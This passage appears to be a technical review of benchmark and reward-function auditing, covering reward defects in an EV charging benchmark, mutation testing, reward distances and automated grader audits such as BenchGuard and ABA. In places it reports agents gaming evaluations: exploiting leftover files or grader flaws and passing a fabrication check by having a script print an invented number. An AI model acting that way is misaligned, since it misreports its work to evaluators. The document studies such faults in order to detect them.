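Testing a few submissions cannot show that errors are rare. If a grader correctly rejects 20 near-misses, its false-pass rate on near-misses could still be as high as 14%, because a grader with that rate would reject all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Zhu and colleagues' 43-item checklist covers far more than these four submissions. A tool such as BenchJack can look for ways to tamper with the grader.

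### Five silent defects in a charging benchmark

In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent assigns electric cars to charging stations on simulated road networks of Rabat and Tangier. The benchmark compares five agents: one that acts randomly, one that follows hand-written rules, and three that learn. The audit found five defects, none of which stopped the simulation or produced an obviously wrong results table.

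The most visible error was in the counter of rejected cars. A car that could not get a place at a station should have counted as one rejection, but the program counted it again every second. In one configuration it recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode, although only 75 cars had set out, so the count was at least 125 times too high. For the four non-random agents, the count was on average about 94 to 103 times too high in Rabat and 9 to 13 times too high in Tangier. The program also stored a penalty for each repeated rejection in the data the agents learned from.

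The second defect nearly removed a penalty for long detours. The program was supposed to divide the distance in metres by 10,000. But for the two neural-network agents, the distance used at the end of a trip had already been divided by the maximum for the city, which was 6,500 metres in Rabat. The penalty for a detour of 3,250 metres should have been 0.325, but it was 0.5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00005. The term could never exceed 0.0001, although its intended weight was 1. A test for constant terms would miss this because the penalty still varied slightly, but a test on a hand-made state with a known distance would catch it.

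The other three defects affected comparisons between agents or reward settings:

- The agents and the simulated station failures shared one random number generator. A learning agent could draw 64 numbers where the random agent drew one, so the two faced different station failures even with the same seed. Gymnasium's checker would not catch this, because no agent draws numbers during the check.
- The program limited rewards to between −2 and 1 as part of an optional fix, but the limit stayed on when the fix was switched off.
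- The documentation described 17 inputs to the neural networks, but the program supplied 13. The four missing inputs described the stations' power.

The audit produced a checklist of eight items:

| Check | It passes if |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | Two agents with the same seed face identical events in the environment |
| Optional fixes | Switching a fix off also switches off its side effects |
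| Units | A known raw input gives a reward term in the expected range |
| Counters | One rejected car adds one to the count, however long it waits |
| Inputs | The documentation, the program and the network agree on their number |
| Shared objective | The same step has the same active reward terms for every agent |
| Old baseline | The "off" setting exactly reproduces an earlier run |
| Repairs | Each repair passes its own small test before a full run |

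According to Moumni and colleagues, each check takes well under a day and none requires repeating the full experiment. The check for a shared objective is incomplete because they have not decided how much a term's size may differ between agents.

### What the audit says about the results

Moumni and colleagues also re-analysed an earlier experiment on the benchmark, which compared two reward settings for one learning agent. The second setting penalised congestion more heavily. It seemed to worsen results in Tangier's morning traffic, where the share of completed trips fell from 81.2% to 78.1% and the energy delivered from 820.5 to 785.8 kilowatt-hours. Taken alone, these differences had p-values of 0.047 and 0.031. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the settings were equally good.

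The experiment included 24 such comparisons (six traffic scenarios times four measures), so a few low p-values could easily arise by chance. No effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests, which required the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05 ÷ 24 = 0.0021.

However, no effect could have passed that test, because each comparison used only seven pairs of runs. The test considers all 2⁷ = 128 ways of assigning a plus or minus sign to the seven differences, so even if all seven point the same way, the p-value is 2/128 = 0.0156. Reaching 0.0021 would have required at least ten pairs. The result therefore neither supports the apparent harm nor shows that the two settings were equally good.

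A new set of 56 runs tested the shared random number generator in 28 matched pairs, each with one run using the shared generator and one using separate generators. The sequence of station failures differed between the two runs in every pair. Separating the generators had no detectable effect on the comparison between the two reward settings, but this analysis could not have detected an effect because it also used seven seeds and corrected for eight tests.

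The checklist later helped find two more defects in the same benchmark. One crashed the program the first time a station was full, so someone would have noticed it anyway. The other, which is better evidence for the checklist, kept cars from leaving after they finished charging, so the stations stayed full through 585 consecutive recorded episodes. Moumni and colleagues found it by comparing the program's records with the simulator's.

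Ordinary inspection found three further defects that the checklist had missed. A run set up for one traffic period ran all three periods because its parallel processes had loaded the wrong settings. A results file had no column names if a run skipped training, and some code corrupted the output that a test was recording. All three defects were outside the reward code. They suggest that authors should also log the settings each process actually uses and check the output files from every way of running the program.

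The main limitation is that the checklist's creators tried it only on their own benchmark. Nobody has yet shown how many defects it would find in someone else's.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Tests may pass because they are too weak to detect a bug. In mutation testing, a programmer plants small faults in working code and checks whether any test fails. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and testers say a test "kills" a mutant if it detects the fault. The share of mutants killed is the mutation score.

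For Ant, an author could make faulty copies of the reward code that set every contact force to zero, give the survival bonus after a fall, or remove the weight from the control cost. If all the tests still pass on one of these copies, the author knows which check to add. This takes only minutes because it requires no training. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested their own program in a similar way, by planting faults in the tools of agent benchmarks.

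Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *µPRL*, based a mutation tool for reinforcement learning on faults that programmers had reported on GitHub and Stack Exchange. The most common fault was a poorly designed reward function, with 15 cases. Five cases involved flags that wrongly marked the end of an episode or a timeout. The team derived 15 ways of planting faults and put eight into the tool.

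Three of the 15 concern rewards: changing the discount factor, making the reward sparser and changing its scale. The tool includes only the first, because the other two need code written for each environment. The discount factor is usually a setting of the learning algorithm, so the tool doesn't plant any faults in native reward code.

Thomas and colleagues measured how well the tool separates strong tests from weak ones. They trained ten normal agents and ten agents with a planted fault, then tested whether a set of starting positions revealed a difference in how often they succeeded. Difficult starting positions served as the strong tests and easy ones as the weak tests. With one algorithm on Humanoid, the difficult positions detected 17% of the faulty agents on average and the easy ones detected none. This result receives the maximum score on their measure, although the difficult positions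 missed most of the faults.

Mutation testing measures only how well tests detect the faults someone thought to plant. Some mutants make no practical difference. If a programmer changes Ant's height limit from "at least 0.2 metres" to "more than 0.2 metres", a test will almost never detect the change, because the torso is hardly ever at exactly 0.2 metres.

### Distances between reward functions

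After rewriting a reward function, a maintainer may want to know whether it still describes the same task. Comparing the reward values directly is too strict if the new version uses a different scale. Training agents on both versions is slow, and a difference in the agents' behaviour might come from the learning algorithm.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) explains two ways to measure the distance between reward functions without training an agent. Both build on a result from 1999. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ does not change which policies are best. Researchers call this potential-based shaping and often use it to speed up learning.

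The older method, EPIC, first removes the effect of shaping. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from a dataset. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over many steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

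Because S and S′ are independent, EPIC also evaluates the reward on impossible moves. In Ant, two states from the dataset might be 10 metres apart, and covering that distance in one 0.05-second step would earn a forward reward of 200. The newer method, DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose next states that the agent could roughly reach. Wulfe and colleagues designed it for rewards learned by a neural network, which can be wildly wrong for moves unlike those in the training data. In their two simulated tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did.

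A maintainer could use either distance as a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. But a small distance would not rule out the faults in this report. If a missing penalty varies independently of the rest of the reward and only 0.5% as much, the distance is about 0.0025, ignoring the adjustment for shaping. A maintainer could easily dismiss that as noise. Comparing the contact cost separately is a better way to detect its loss.

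EPIC can give a distance of zero between two reward functions that lead to different behaviour. It compares rewards by correlation, which ignores added constants, so raising a survival bonus from 1 to 5 on every step does not change the distance. Yet in Reda and colleagues' experiment, a bonus of 5 led Walker2D to balance in place instead of walking. EPIC cannot detect this change because it correlates rewards over separate steps and ignores when episodes end.

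The distances also don't account for reward scale, which seems to have mattered in training on Meta-World. They are most useful when maintainers have redesigned a reward and want to find the tasks that changed most. If a reward is supposed to stay the same, the saved steps from the dependency test are a stricter check.

### Sanity checks for the design

Reward code can implement its formula correctly even when the formula is bad. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight sanity checks for catching bad formulas. They applied the checks to 19 papers on training self-driving cars in simulation and studied ten in detail.

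One check is to compare the returns of two episodes that people would easily rank. In one, a car drives halfway to its destination and crashes, and in the other it stays parked. Nine of the papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

An author can also calculate how much risk the reward accepts. Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip returns 100, a crash halfway returns −50, and staying parked returns 0. If the car completes a share p of its trips, driving and parking have the same expected return when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p is one-third. A car that completes more than a third of its trips earns more by driving, even if it crashes on all the others. At exactly one-third, it travels 10 kilometres per crash. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as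 Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine papers, however, was about a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

A realistic penalty for crashing could stop an untrained car from ever driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a lower penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well.

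An author can also check for rewards that encourage a method instead of an outcome, and for loopholes that trained agents have exploited. At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward functions that encouraged methods, such as staying in the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

The other four are warning signs: missing goals, goals counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions. Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward, discount factor, ending rule and length of a step.

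These checks depend on judgement, because people have to agree on which episode is better and what counts as a method. They also work on Ant, where discounting can determine whether a robot that runs and then falls scores higher than one that stands still. An author should compare episodes using both the return in the results table and the return that agents will maximize.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

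Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the reward until the agent did well. A benchmark author who works this way may choose a reward that gives the algorithm used for tuning an advantage over every other algorithm on the benchmark.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

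One study trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score collected during training. Changing only the discount factor or learning rate almost completely reshuffled the ranking. The correlations between rankings were 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

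One reward function gave an average score of 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had picked it because the gap was so large, so luck probably exaggerated the difference. When they repeated the test with 30 new runs, the averages implied by their reported ranges were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still more than a ninefold difference.

They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to design a reward for the same task. For 53% of the submitted rewards, the best policy under the reward was not the best policy for the task in at least one layout. Most participants had judged how good each state was by itself, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 points for each step the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and keep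 drinking.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, meaning that one of their earlier rewards did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is loose, because a participant with four rewards had several chances to meet it, and the final reward might still have been the best on average.

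These results come from one small grid world, and the scores count fast learning as well as good final behaviour. The correlations could be higher in other tasks. A benchmark author can reduce the risk by settling the reward before comparing algorithms, or by tuning it with several algorithms and then testing it with one not used in the tuning. In the grid world, the true score was the best reward for two of the four algorithms, so the author should also try the plain success criterion before adding anything to it.

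## Automated audits of benchmark graders

Benchmark developers can have a language model read all of a task's files and look for contradictions between them, instead of writing tests for each task by hand. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, an auditing tool that found such a contradiction in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. One instruction tells the agent to analyse a file called ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch, which reviewers could see only by comparing the instruction with the solution.

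### How BenchGuard reads a task

BenchGuard puts the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the software environment into a single prompt. The prompt takes the model through six phases:

1. Work out from the instruction what output the task requires.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and check that it produces this output.
3. Trace the grading script and check that it tests what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid format.
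4. Look for missing information that an agent could not discover from its files.
5. Look for problems in the environment, such as a missing package.
6. Merge reports that a single repair would fix, and split reports that combine two faults.

In every report, the model must cite the conflicting lines, suggest a repair and name one of 14 types of fault. Three types concern the reference solution, five the grader, three the instruction and three the environment. The model also gives its confidence from 0 to 1, and BenchGuard drops reports below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that these confidence scores are uncalibrated, so a person still has to check the reports.

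### Results on two science benchmarks

The ScienceAgentBench team confirmed 12 defects: seven in instructions, four in reference solutions and one in a grader. The faulty grader was for a task that required chemical structures in SMILES, a text notation. It checked for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so it rejected answers in the required format.

Working only from the task files, Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 defects, and four other models found seven each. These figures probably overstate the models' detection rates, because the list of 12 came from the audits and so could not include a defect that every model missed.

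BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, offers a fairer test. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and corrected 17, and Tu and colleagues divide those corrections into 24 issues. Opus 4.6 found 13 of them, and the five models together found 20. This is weak evidence of how well the models find mistakes in grading code, because 21 of the issues were gaps or ambiguities in the instructions and the other three were errors in the reference solutions.

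The count of 20 also depends on which model judges whether a report matches an expert's correction. The main result used Gemini 3.0 Flash. The count was 19 with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Auditing the 50 tasks with all five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang et al., May 2026) presents a more elaborate tool, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA). One agent downloads a benchmark and writes a script that lists each task's files in a standard format. A second agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, then audits one task at a time. It can follow grading code from file to file, whereas BenchGuard's model is limited to the text in its prompt.

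Under ABA's rubric, the auditor imagines five competent developers who can read the instruction but not the tests. The task has a fault if most of them would write solutions that fail the tests. The fault is minor if a developer could close the gap with some effort, for example by reading the project's history. It is major if developers would have to guess or if the tests check the wrong thing.

ABA reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share with major faults was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in safety benchmarks (42.2%). In mathematics, 65% of the major faults were in the instructions, while in safety benchmarks about half were in the grading.

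A human reviewer confirmed a fault in a question from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. The model is given an image of a fresco by Fra Angelico and has to identify the kind of place he painted it for. The answer in the key is a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent in Florence, so a model that recognises the work loses the point.

An audit cost about $0.60 per task on average, so the whole study probably cost roughly $20,000. BenchGuard with Opus 4.6 cost $0.12 per task on BIXBench. With the same model, ABA found 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues, compared with BenchGuard's 13, and both found the same number of ScienceAgentBench defects. Being able to explore files therefore helped only slightly on these two benchmarks.

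### Faults that the auditors missed

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently proposed fixes for 21 faults. ABA found 14 of them with the help of agent runs. The faults it missed included leftover files that let an agent cheat.

On SWE-bench Verified, ABA read only the task files and reported faults in 57 of the 500 tasks, 21 of them major. OpenAI's engineers had found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks they reviewed. If the engineers were right about all 82, ABA missed at least 25 flawed tasks.

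The rubric also limits what an auditor looks for. ABA reported major faults in 4 of FrontierSWE's 17 tasks, while BenchJack, which searches for ways to tamper with a grader, exploited all 17. ABA reported no major faults in tau2-bench's telecom tasks, but the later tool-contract audit found a missing phone-line check there.

### False alarms and confirmed reports

Wang and colleagues had people review samples of ABA's reports from 12 well-known benchmarks. The reviewers judged 73% of 56 reports of major faults fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. None of the 12 benchmarks came from the safety or medical groups, where ABA reported the most faults. The 25.7% figure is therefore based mostly on unchecked reports, and its accuracy for safety and medical benchmarks is unknown.

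BenchGuard's five models produced 383 reports on the 50 BIXBench tasks, and 272 of these did not even partly match any expert correction. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 in under an hour and judged 24 of them, covering five tasks, to be strong candidates for real faults. In one of those tasks, the grader removed the minus sign from answers. Most of the other 248 reports were about reasonable scientific choices, supposedly missing information that the agent already had, or grading problems with no demonstrated harm.

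*Veritas* describes a stricter procedure, in which a second model tries to refute each report and any doubt counts against the report. The first model made 723 reports about 82 graders in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and 158 survived this check. The researchers turned 70 of these into test solutions and ran them through the real graders. The graders behaved as predicted in 36 cases and differently in two. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution failed to get full marks in the researchers' set-up.

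The second model rejected reports mainly because they described intended behaviour or exaggerated the harm (83% of rejections), and rarely because they misread code or invented numbers (4%).

Disagreement between models and an answer key is weaker evidence of an error in the key than a contradiction from a cited source. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions where models tended to agree on an answer other than the official one. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked 998 of these questions and found the official answer was usually right.

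| Reports checked | Method | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 major faults from ABA | Human review | 73% |
| 30 minor faults from ABA | Human review | 63% |
| 25 major faults in SWE-bench Verified, from ABA with agent runs | Human review | 92% |
| 70 faults in *Veritas* | Test solutions run through the grader | 51%, with 44% inconclusive |
| 998 cybersecurity answers | Search by another model | 24% |

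None of these studies reports what share of all reports the benchmark maintainers confirmed. The ScienceAgentBench team confirmed the 12 defects, but Tu and colleagues do not say how many reports BenchGuard made on the other 90 tasks. They also audited ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild programs from scratch, and got 114 reports on 45 of 200 tasks. The maintainers confirmed some of these, but the paper does not state how many. Wang and colleagues compared ABA's reports with repairs that maintainers had proposed independently, which tests for missed faults better than for false alarms.

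### Telling an unfair test from a hard one

Under ABA's rubric, the auditor should report nothing if a task is clear but difficult. Testing whether auditors can follow that rule requires a set of tasks known to be fair and very hard, and none of the studies used one. The closest control is in *Veritas*, where the auditor reported nothing about a grader written to be correct and found the planted fault in another, but two graders are too few to estimate an error rate.

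An auditor that sees an agent fail a task might wrongly attribute the failure to a flaw in the task. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether the extra reports ABA produced when given agent runs were concentrated on failed tasks. On most benchmarks they weren't, since ABA also flagged many tasks that the agent had passed. This is some evidence against such a bias, but it doesn't show that the failed tasks ABA flagged were unfair.

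In Dong and colleagues' review of computer-use agents, the two language-model judges disagreed on 74 of the 150 failed runs, either about whether the agent was at fault or about what kind of mistake it had made.

Human reviewers' decisions can also be hard to understand. In one task from the Toolathlon benchmark, agents had to list official web sources for AI models. ABA reported that the only address the grader accepted for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a private user's copy. The complaint looks reasonable, but the reviewer rejected it, and the paper does not explain why.

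### Auditing with and without agent runs

An author can audit the task files before release, when no agent has tried the benchmark. Records of agent runs add evidence about how someone else interpreted the instruction and whether the environment worked. Tu and colleagues compared the two approaches with five models:

| Issues found exactly | ScienceAgentBench, files only | With agent programs | BIXBench, files only | With agent summaries |
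|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 8 | 11 of 24 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| All five together | 11 | 12 | 20 | 21 |

The agents' full programs helped four of the five models on ScienceAgentBench. Short summaries of the agents' work gave mixed results on BIXBench, where Opus 4.6 did much worse with them. Tu and colleagues think the summaries contained too little detail. With so few issues, chance could also explain some of the differences.

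Wang and colleagues ran ABA on eight benchmarks, both with agent runs and with the files alone. With agent runs, the share of tasks in which ABA reported a major fault was 8.5 percentage points higher on average. Only 53% of the major faults it reported with agent runs also received a major rating from the files alone. Some problems, such as a website that had changed, appeared only in the runs. ABA's reports were also more often correct with agent runs (92% against 73%), but the reports checked for each figure came from different sets of benchmarks.

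### Scores after repairs and removals

After BenchGuard's reports, the ScienceAgentBench team released a repaired version. Success rates rose from 6.5% to 8.2% for Qwen3-8B, from 9.1% to 10.3% for Qwen3-14B, and from 14.7% to 15.0% for Qwen3-32B, leaving their order unchanged. On a different measure, a further-trained Qwen3-8B fell from 43.1% to 41.2%, which Tu and colleagues took as a sign that the old version had scored it too high.

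Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks instead of repairing them, which raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The top three agents on SWE-bench Verified kept their ranks. When the team removed tasks with either major or minor faults, one agent lower down rose eight places and another fell eight. Removing only the tasks with major faults moved most of the leading agents by two places or fewer.

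These increases are weaker evidence than the changes on the repaired benchmark, because removing any group of tasks that agents often fail raises the average score, whether the tasks are unfair or just hard. Only rerunning the agents on repaired versions of the removed tasks can show how many they would have passed.

### Auditors and agents from the same family

ABA's auditor is a Claude model, and many of the agents on these leaderboards also use Claude. If both misread an instruction in the same way, the auditor might flag the instruction as faulty, and removing the task would help Claude agents more than other agents. None of the studies tested for this directly.

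ABA's results on Terminal-Bench 2 allow a rough check of whether removing flagged tasks favors Claude, because they include one agent program, ForgeCode, with three models. Removing all flagged tasks raised ForgeCode's score by 6.4 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 5.7 with GPT-5.4 and 7.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude gained no clear advantage, but on a benchmark of 89 tasks, these increases differ by the equivalent of only one or two tasks.

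Auditing with models from several companies reduces the risk that they all miss the same bugs, but it produces more reports to check. If BenchGuard had kept only the BIXBench issues that at least three of its five models found, it would have caught 11 instead of 20.

### Checking individual scores

BenchGuard and ABA look for faults in a benchmark's design. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, instead check individual scores after the benchmark has recorded them. Their October proposal trusts a pass only if it meets four conditions:

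- The benchmark's own grader confirms the pass when it runs again on the saved output.
- The agent calculated the answer or legitimately read it from a file, and did not just type in a plausible value.
- The agent did not make a serious false claim about its work.
- Five runs of the task all end in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

GPT-5.5 labels some of the evidence by a majority of three votes, but fixed rules determine whether the pass is trusted. The recorded score stays the same.

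Sediqin and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam and 66 from Terminal-Bench, with five agents on each. The table shows how many recorded passes remained as they added conditions.

| Condition | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pass | 84 | 180 |
| Grader confirms it | 50 | 156 |
| Five runs also agree | 34 | 90 |
| Answer also earned, with no serious false claim | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

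A pass that fails these checks can still be correct. On Agents' Last Exam, 10 of the 34 passes rejected at the first step came from tasks whose grader the researchers could not rerun. An agent that solves a task in three of five runs may have solved it properly in the recorded run. The share of undeserved passes could therefore be far below the 77.4% that the method rejected.

The results of the stability check also vary between rounds of runs. In one round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed bands on 46% of the 50 tasks. In a separate round with the same settings, it changed bands on only 25% of a larger set of 87 tasks that included those 50.

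People reviewed all 63 verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.6 Sol had not earned its answer, and confirmed them all. GPT-5.6 Sol is from the same model family as the judge and received 49 of these verdicts, more than any other agent in the main experiment, so the judge was not obviously lenient towards it. The review did not cover runs that the judge had cleared, where leniency would be easier to miss.

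In another test, the researchers inserted the correct answer into runs that had passed the check. The check caught 36 of 38 cases where the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 where a script wrote it. So an agent can avoid detection by having its code print an invented number.

Sediqin and colleagues don't report the cost of their method, but most of it probably comes from running every task five times. BenchGuard needs no agent runs.

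Rerunning a faulty grader also repeats its mistakes. *Veritas* audited 82 Agents' Last Exam tasks and confirmed faults in 27. One grader compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to an agent that assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer". An agent that made this mistake consistently, without trying to cheat, could meet all four conditions, and only an audit of the grader would reveal the error.
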